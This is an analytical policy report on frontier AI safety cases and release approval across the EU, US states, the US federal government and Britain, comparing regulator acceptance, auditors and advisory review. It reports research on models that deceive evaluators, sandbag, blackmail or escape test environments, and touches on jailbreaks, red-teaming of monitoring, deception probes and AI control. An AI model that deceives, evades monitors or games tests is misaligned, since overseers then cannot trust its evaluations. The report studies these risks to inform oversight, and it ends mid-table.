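As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United States or Britain makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its safety case before releasing a frontier model. The strictest laws require a document by about the day of release, but nobody has to approve it. Governments have more power over models already in use. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them from all its customers for more than two weeks.

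| Where | What the developer must file or publish | Who reviews it | Must release wait for approval? | What the government can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A report justifying the model's risks, if the developer has signed the Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | No | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| California | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | No required reviewer | No | Seek fines |
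| New York, from January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports | A state oversight office | No | Seek fines |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | A safety framework | An independent auditor, from January 2028 | No | Seek fines |
| US federal government | Nothing, though developers may share models voluntarily | Security agencies | Not by law | Impose export controls |
| Britain | Nothing, though developers may share models voluntarily | The AI Security Institute | No | Nothing specific to frontier models |

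The table covers only laws and orders that already exist. Several proposals would go further, and at least one would require approval before release.

### The European model report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such risk. These developers must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act says little about how to do this, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs is presumed to comply with the Act (Martino Lena 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Any other developer has to show compliance in its own way.

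Before it releases a model, a developer that signs must write a "Safety and Security Model Report", which is effectively a safety case. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and how large the safety margins are. It must also describe foreseeable conditions in which this justification would no longer hold. The outside reviewers found that DeepMind's safety case lacked such a description.

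The developer normally sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time of release. The developer can send it up to 15 working days late if it has supplied an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The AI Office does not have to reply before the developer releases the model, so a backlog at the office cannot delay the release.

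The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators there are, but it means that a shortage of evaluators leads to less review rather than a later release. When evaluators do take part, they need only test the model, not judge the developer's whole argument.

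The Code deals fairly well with changes to a model. It requires the developer to update its report if the model's abilities change materially, for example through access to new tools. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. In the invented AI case, a developer that had released only the chat version could not add web search and the ability to run code until it had reassessed the risk. But nobody outside the company would have to check the reassessment before the release.

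### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

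The Commission can therefore stop a model it never accepted, as British regulators can stop a chemical plant. But an AI developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission's conclusions before release. If the developer in the invented case sent its report on 1 June, the AI Office might notice in July that the trial had covered the wrong version. By then customers would have been using the version with tools for a month.

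Martino Lena argues that the Commission will also struggle to challenge what it reads, because the Code lets developers decide what counts as an adequate justification. Her example is OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model sometimes refused to do a dangerous task. A refusal could mean that the model was unable to do the task or only that it was unwilling. OpenAI cautiously assumed that the model was able and counted each refusal as a success, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much more reassuring score.

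Her second example is harder to defend on grounds of caution. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model because the company was relying mainly on it being well-behaved. Better tests would not settle whether that was acceptable. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such judgements, and to require developers to explain each judgement. The list would not set a standard, but it would let the AI Office compare companies and ask the outliers why they differ.

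That is only a proposal, as is Hungary's suggestion that the EU place its own safety teams inside frontier AI companies. This would let officials see how a developer reached its conclusions before the developer wrote them up.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the published framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

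A developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases the model. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, large developers must summarize their risk assessments in the report and say whether outside evaluators took part. SB 53 does not require them to use outside evaluators.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that this reporting has suddenly made an emergency planning office an important overseer of frontier AI. The public can't request these documents, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, but the office publishes combined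 figures on incidents each year. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break the rules.

The invented developer could comply with SB 53 and still release its model on 1 June. It would publish a summary of its trial that day, and a careful reader might notice that the participants had used the chat version, but the law doesn't make anyone responsible for checking. If the summary was misleading, the developer might later have to pay a fine.

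New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has much the same core, but adds an oversight office and allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. In 2025 the legislature passed a stronger version that prohibited the release of a frontier model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's negotiations over the final text removed both this prohibition and a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audit requirement partly to heavy influence from industry.

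Illinois kept the audits in SB 315. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits starting a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor must have suitable experience and gets access to all the materials it needs, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026). This legal right to access would be an improvement, since METR had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's evidence.

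But the Illinois auditor judges whether the developer kept its promises and doesn't have to decide whether the promises are good enough. If the invented developer's framework required a trial before each release, but didn't require testing the version customers would receive, the auditor could report that the developer had followed its framework. A company with a demanding framework might do worse in the audit than one with a vague one. An annual audit may also come months after the release.

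The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, with shared definitions, in which each law adds to the one before. A developer can therefore prepare one framework for all three.

### The case for starting with transparency

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The shortage of settled tests for frontier models gives this view some support. A legislature that prescribed a particular test in 2024 might now be requiring developers to run a test that all new models pass or all fail.

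Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report. They write that acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions, and the government then verifies what they say.

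SB 53's weakness is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without compulsory outside checks, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. An official can easily see that a company has published no framework, but needs inside knowledge to see that a published risk assessment rests on a bad experiment.

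Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be California's last law on the subject. They want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before allowing its release. SB 53 does not provide for such a check.

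### What California may do next

California has since passed two laws on auditors. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A developer that passes an audit under SB 813 could mention it in court if it were sued over harm from its model, but the audit would not decide the case. The state has until May 2027 to set out how it will choose the organisations.

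On 18 November 2026, California's government proposed much stronger controls. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

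These recommendations are not law. If the legislature adopts them, the verifier's influence will depend on whether a developer must wait for the verifier's report before releasing a model. If so, the verifier would have influence similar to a railway assessor's. Otherwise, the arrangement would be closer to an Illinois audit with a better standard.

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. He argued that it was out of step with the pace of the technology, according to a history of SB 53 in Lawfare. The administration now cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

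New legislation could still take a while. California's bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of the legislature votes for an earlier date, and Moses expects the federal government to challenge any binding standard.

### A voluntary federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

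The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, but not necessarily before public release. The order does not say what happens if the government finds a serious problem.

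Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some people feared that even a voluntary review could turn into licensing, as Lawfare reported. OpenAI quickly said it would take part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

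The review is voluntary and its tests concern only cyberattacks, so it would not cover the invented developer's claim about biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if important developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

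On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was available to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that day.

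The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something that did not need one before. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of computer chips to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

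The government was worried that someone could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, but it did not publish its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood the technique to amount to asking Fable to read some computer code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it saw, this had revealed a few minor, known weaknesses that other companies' models could also find.

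Anthropic added that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, and that none had found a way around them that worked for a wide range of cyberattacks. Anthropic thought that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

An outsider can't judge who was right, because Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and the government may have known more than it told the company. If a regulator refused to accept an offshore safety case, the operator would at least have a list of unresolved issues from the regulator's specialists and could appeal.

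The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. A letter of 30 June then removed the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

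Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. That scale could have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government apparently disagreed about whether one jailbreak mattered.

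### Is this licensing?

OpenAI had planned to release its model GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider launch.

Think tanks that disagree about most regulation have called the result a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had made approval compulsory. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion in August, arguing that the government now decided which standards models had to meet, who got early access, and when the public got access.

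In law, this is still a power to prohibit. No rule made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 without permission, and two episodes in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably ask before releasing its own. For that developer, the practical effect is close to that of an acceptance requirement. One important difference is that an offshore operator knows it can't proceed until the regulator replies, while an AI developer that hears nothing from Washington can legally release its model but can't be sure that a letter won't arrive after the launch.

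The criteria are also secret. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

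Developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them safer, and attackers might learn what to look for. These risks may justify classifying the tests, but they are a weaker reason to hide which models need testing. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested the government could keep its tests secret but publish a threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

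Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework, while most developers of open-source models had not. In June this year, the ICLE, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, had supported voluntary review in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* but warned of this kind of advantage for established companies.

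The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It objects mainly to the lack of limits on officials' power. For example, officials could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but require the government to disclose them and let courts review them. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the main law under which companies challenge federal agencies in court.

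Other critics regretted that the order had ruled out compulsory review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argued that compulsory review would have to be built on a government test for dangerous abilities. The article appeared eight days before the letter to Anthropic. The government has since shown that it will block a model, but it still has no published test or procedure for applying one.

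### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave states free to keep stronger laws, but they differ in how a review would end.

| Proposal, December 2026 | Would release have to wait for approval? | Main difference from the other two |
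|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes, for advanced models | Makes approval a condition of release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Not as a general rule | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Not as a general rule | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

Of the three, only the MONITOR Act would bring frontier AI close to the offshore arrangement. How close depends partly on whether the law would treat a missed deadline as approval.

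The SAFE AI Act would give officials a better chance of finding problems early. An evaluator working at the invented developer could have known in February that staff were using a version with tools, and asked why the trial did not cover it. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace of recent releases, developers would have replaced today's models several times by then.

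The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without first setting a binding safety standard. The regulator would be free to respond to new dangers, but developers might find it hard to know in advance what their safety cases had to show. The regulator could partly solve this by publishing guidance, as HSE did for offshore safety cases.

Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would require the federal government to license and supervise the organisations that large developers hire to audit them, according to DLA Piper. Developers would still choose and pay their auditors, which could put auditors under the same pressure QinetiQ faced, but the risk of losing their licences would give them some reason to resist.

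Anthropic's own draft would let a court block a release. This is consistent with the company's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A judge would presumably want to hear why the government thought a jailbreak was dangerous, and Anthropic could bring its own experts to reply. That would have helped in June. But judges have no special knowledge of AI, and the government could persuade one before a launch only if it had already found the danger, so the developer would benefit from any delay in finding it.

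### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain has the longest experience of binding safety cases but no binding law on frontier models. The Labour Party promised one in its 2024 election manifesto. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, the government has instead taken powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make rules on AI safety. The powers mainly concern illegal AI-generated content, and the government had not used them by October 2026.

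The AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release. Developers give it access voluntarily, so it can't examine a model before release if the developer refuses. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Anthropic later gave it no early access to Mythos 5.1, as Martino Lena notes. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

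If the institute finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it can't order the developer to delay the release. The hypothetical developer could receive a detailed warning on 31 May about its trial and release the model the next morning without breaking any British law on frontier AI.

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee proposed to change this. Its report *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* recommends a separate regulator with the power to delay or prohibit a release. With a separate regulator, developers may speak more openly to the institute's testers, who could not punish them, and the institute would not have to defend its advice as a legal decision. But the two bodies would compete for the same few experts, and the regulator would need a way to see the institute's results. The government normally has two months to respond to such a report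 and does not have to accept it.

The power to delay could matter more often than the power to prohibit. On 1 June, the reviewer in the invented case is halfway through the file and has found nothing wrong, so she has no grounds to prohibit the release. She could reasonably ask for another three weeks, but a British regulator could insist on them only if Parliament let it delay a release simply because its review was unfinished.

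## Which arrangement suits frontier AI?

All the main proposals for frontier AI would have someone besides the developer judge a safety case. They differ on who should review it and whether the developer should have to wait for the result or obey it.

### Acceptance by a regulator

A safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Requiring regulator acceptance gives that assumption legal force, because the developer cannot release the model until the regulator is convinced. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt about a model that might help kill thousands of people. The developer should have to do the convincing, because it knows most about the model and earns money from releasing it.

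Buhl and colleagues supply much of the argument for acceptance, though they don't insist on it. They think developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can produce an adequate safety case. They find it hard to imagine a real system that is safe for reasons nobody could write down. They also think safety cases suit the industry better than fixed rules do, because the technology changes quickly, developers know more than regulators, and only a handful of rich companies would bear the cost.

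These points are better reasons to require a safety case than to require a regulator's acceptance of it. Buhl and colleagues mention that a regulator could instead read the case after an accident, to decide whether the developer had been negligent. They also see problems with relying on a regulator's judgement. A poor case may pass, officials have more room to favour a company than under fixed rules, and outsiders may not notice because much of the case is secret.

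Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technical systems. No safety case can rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety about rare and severe failures. Official acceptance would probably make that worse, although an auditor or adviser would miss the same unknown danger.

A developer can also set up a kind of acceptance inside the company. Buhl and colleagues sketch a process in which one team writes the safety case, another reviews and approves it, and senior managers then decide whether to release the model. They recommend that developers commit not to deploy future generations of models until a case has passed this review. Internal reviewers can start early and see almost everything. But managers who make such a rule can usually change it, and the reviewers may worry about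 their jobs, as some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA did.

### Private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors do most of the work and public bodies supervise them. It argues that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, that auditors who visit several developers can spread good practice among them, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. The last argument looks stronger since June, when the US government suddenly restricted two of Anthropic's models without publishing its evidence.

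Audits can differ a lot in depth, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor had to rely on the developer's claims without verifying them.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, and limited internal information | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
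| AAL-2 | Months | Full safety cases, samples of training logs, and staff in several departments | Hidden training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

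In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the developer's description of its trial and miss the mismatch. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the model it examined is the one the developer deploys, so it would probably notice that customers would get a version with tools.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if developers and governments invested heavily.

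Each audit would list the conditions its findings depend on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and a finding would lapse when one of its conditions changed. If the developer gave its chat model web search, the old opinion would lapse immediately rather than at the next annual audit. The auditor would need continuous monitoring to catch changes the developer did not report.

The weak point is auditors' financial dependence on the developers they audit. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the findings, and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. But an auditor may still hope for more work, as QinetiQ did. Financial auditing deals with this partly by treating a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors could find that limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers.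 Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on their clients.

An auditor's opinion also does not stop anything by itself. The proposal relies on insurers, investors and government buyers to prefer audited models, and some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues intend audits to complement regulation, so a regulator could use the opinion in its own decision.

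### Starting with advice

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government could first require safety cases without giving the regulator any power to block a model or punish its developer. Officials would learn how to read the cases, and the government could add powers if it found evidence of serious risk. The review body could also begin by giving advice and make binding decisions later, which would avoid giving a veto to people who have never reviewed a frontier safety case.

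Advice has already led to some improvements. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways around unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies then strengthened those safeguards.

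These examples show that developers listen when an outsider finds a fault they can fix. They are weaker evidence that a developer would listen to advice not to release a model at all, because withholding a model would cost much more than repairing a filter.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual route from notification to approval. Developers would first tell the government about any planned training run above a computing power threshold. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval before training begins. Requirements for release would grow in similar steps, from sharing the company's own test results to independent testing and then a regulator's decision. Auditors would check large data centres for secret training runs, and companies that refused to take part could lose access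 to the most advanced chips.

Belfield would start the review before training because people often discover what a model can do only after it exists, when someone could already steal it. Computing power is a rough guide to ability that a regulator can measure in advance. But the plan assumes that ability will keep depending mainly on computing power, and that each company will do only one or two frontier training runs a year. Belfield accepts that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the argument for the plan. A computing power threshold would also miss the tools added in the invented case.

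A gradual plan also needs a rule for when to move to the next stage. Belfield says only that requirements would tighten as abilities and risks grow, which could leave a government arguing about whether they had grown enough while developers released the models in question. During the advisory stage, the regulator could help settle this by recording how often developers acted on its objections and how often the objections later proved right.

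### When does a binding review beat advice?

A simple mathematical model can compare two laws under which the same reviewer might examine an AI model. One requires the developer to obey an objection, and the other lets the developer ignore it. The values below are invented, and the amounts could be in millions of pounds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.02 |
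| s | Chance that the review detects the danger | 0.6 |
| L | Loss if the developer releases a dangerous model | 10,000 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer objects to a safe model | 0.1 |
| B | Benefit lost if the developer holds back a safe model | 200 |
| h | Chance that the developer heeds an objection it could ignore | 0.7 |
| D | Extra cost of delay under a binding review | 20 |

The model is dangerous, and the reviewer notices, with probability ps. Obeying that objection avoids the loss L, so correct objections are worth psL on average. The reviewer objects to a safe model with probability (1 − p)f, and obeying that mistake costs B. If the developer obeyed every objection, the review would therefore be worth:

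psL − (1 − p)fB

Under advice, the developer obeys only a fraction h of the objections, so the review is worth h times this amount. A binding review adds the remaining fraction, 1 − h, but also the cost of delay:

gain from binding review = (1 − h)[psL − (1 − p)fB] − D

With the values in the table, correct objections add 120 and mistaken ones subtract 19.6, for a net value of 100.4. If the review were only advisory, the developer would ignore objections that account for 30% of this value. Making the review binding therefore adds about 30, or about 10 after subtracting 20 for delay.

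This reviewer objects to 11% of models, and about nine in ten of the objections are mistaken. A binding review is still slightly better than an advisory one because releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one, but small changes in these figures could reverse the result.

| What changes | Gain from binding review |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About +10 |
| The review detects 30% of dangerous models instead of 60% | About −8 |
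| The developer heeds 90% of objections instead of 70% | About −10 |
| The chance of danger is 1% instead of 2% | About −8 |
| Delay costs 40 instead of 20 | About −10 |
| The loss from a dangerous release is 20,000 instead of 10,000 | About +46 |

If the other values stay the same, a binding review is better than an advisory one only if it detects more than about 43% of dangerous models, or if developers would voluntarily heed fewer than about 80% of objections. A binding decision therefore makes most sense when the reviewer is good at detecting dangerous models and the developer is likely to ignore advice, since a poor reviewer with a veto mainly adds delay.

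Publicity and law can also change h. Suppose developers had to answer each objection in public, and this raised h from 0.7 to 0.8 without delay. That would be worth about 10, as much as making the review binding. The weak response to the FDA's duty to explain itself suggests that the details of such a rule matter a lot. Liability might also raise h.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that advice arrives in time, but METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports after customers had the models. If an advisory reviewer finished before release only half the time, advice would lose half its value, and the gain from a binding review would rise from about 10 to about 45. Requiring developers to wait for advice would recover most of the lost value, but it would also bring back much of the harm from delay.

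It also assumes that the reviewer works equally well under both laws. A developer that needs acceptance has more reason to answer questions. If this raised the detection rate from 30% under advice to 60% under a binding review, the gain would be about 52. But an official who expects to be blamed for a disaster may become too cautious. If wrongful objections rose from 10% under advice to 30% under a binding review, advice would be better by about 29.

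Developers may also treat good and bad objections differently. They might accept a well-supported objection more readily, which favours an advisory review. But the most dangerous model may also be the most capable and profitable, so developers may be least willing to hold it back. If they heeded only half of the correct objections but 70% of the mistaken ones, the gain from a binding review would be about 34.

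The formula adds up losses and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. Much of B goes to the developer and its customers, while most of L may fall on people who never used the model. The formula also leaves out the accidents that a developer prevents by preparing for review, which offshore companies' experience suggests could be a large part of the benefit of review.

It breaks down if L is human extinction and someone treats that loss as infinite, because even a tiny chance of extinction would justify any delay. Feakins and colleagues point out that ordinary risk assessment has the same problem. They suggest the British test of whether risk has been reduced as low as reasonably practicable. This makes a decision possible, but someone still has to judge how much money is too much to spend on reducing a small chance of catastrophe.

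### Can the evidence support acceptance?

Critics of present safety evidence have a serious objection to regulator acceptance, because its value depends heavily on the detection rate. If reviewers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the power to refuse is of no use to them.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why more testing may not help. Most safety tests record what a model does. A model that hides a harmful objective during the tests produces the same record as one without such an objective, so a reviewer can't tell from the record which one she has. Seth and Sankarapu closely examined seven laws and guidelines, and each relied on at least one claim that outside reviewers could not fully check with their usual access.

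The problem is worse when models recognise that someone is testing them. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers blackmailed people or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and could tell tests from real use. METR had a similar worry about Opus 4.6.

But this objection does not apply equally to every claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrow questions, such as whether a model has a particular ability or performs much worse for one group of people. The claim about novices in the invented case is fairly narrow, and the main fault in its evidence was that the developer tested the wrong version. A regulator could have refused that case without knowing anything about the model's hidden objectives. Even so, the trial's results could be misleading if the model deliberately did badly.

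Looking inside the model might help with the harder claims. A linear probe is a simple statistical test for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the probes would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response they caught. Outside reviewers also rarely get the access they need to run a probe.

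Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an independent verifier repeats the developer's internal tests in a sealed computing environment and publishes the result even if the tests fail. They think parts of this are possible now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not yet on the largest models. If the method doesn't work, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

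Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the finished model, and want evidence from earlier stages too. An engineer would first try to remove the danger, for example by keeping information about weapons out of the training data. The engineer would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add safeguards for the requests that still got through. Finally, the duty holder would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A reviewer who can check each step can rely less on the last test.

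This criticism is a better argument for hold points than for advice. By the time a developer submits a finished model, its training data is hard to change, whether the reviewer is an adviser or a regulator. Feakins and colleagues also think safe organisations matter more as models become more capable, and a reviewer can examine an organisation before it trains the model.

A third party could also write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator might read one alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases, but that history is a poor reason not to try using both. The outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case built counter-arguments of this kind, and a regulator could easily test whether such arguments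 expose faults that an ordinary review misses.

### Does weak evidence favour advice or refusal?

Seth and Sankarapu want voluntary access and more modest claims, while Buhl and colleagues would keep sufficiently dangerous systems out of use until the evidence improves. The decision model shows why sensible people might disagree. Suppose a regulator can't tell which AI models are dangerous and refuses them all. With the illustrative values, it avoids an average loss of 200 but gives up benefits of 196, so refusal is worth only 4, compared with about 70 for advice from the original reviewer.

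If the chance of danger were 5% instead of 2%, refusing everything would be worth 310 and advice would be worth about 197. They would be worth the same at just over 3%. When evidence is weak, refusal is therefore better only if the model was fairly likely to be dangerous in the first place, and weak evidence also makes that chance hard to estimate. The calculation treats refusal as permanent, so it undervalues a six-month refusal during which the developer runs a better test.

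A regulator can also accept a narrower claim. A developer that can't show its model has no hidden objectives might still be able to show that the model could do little harm if it had them. For example, the developer could deny the model internet access and have people check every change the model makes to important code. Safety researchers call this approach control. Reviewers can test the restrictions by attacking them, much as METR's staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring.

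Control is a practical response to weak evidence because regulators can limit what a model may do instead of having to trust it or ban it. It works only while the restrictions hold, and each new permission weakens the argument. A developer could argue much more convincingly that it controls a model used by five researchers in a closed laboratory than one running on millions of customers' computers.

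### Different rules for different decisions

Carmakers grade a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it, and how well someone could control it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies the same idea to AI, which helps explain why one kind of review may not suit every decision. A developer can restrict its own staff's use of a model within minutes and withdraw an online service within hours, but it can't withdraw a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, once others have copied them.

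| Decision | Before it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
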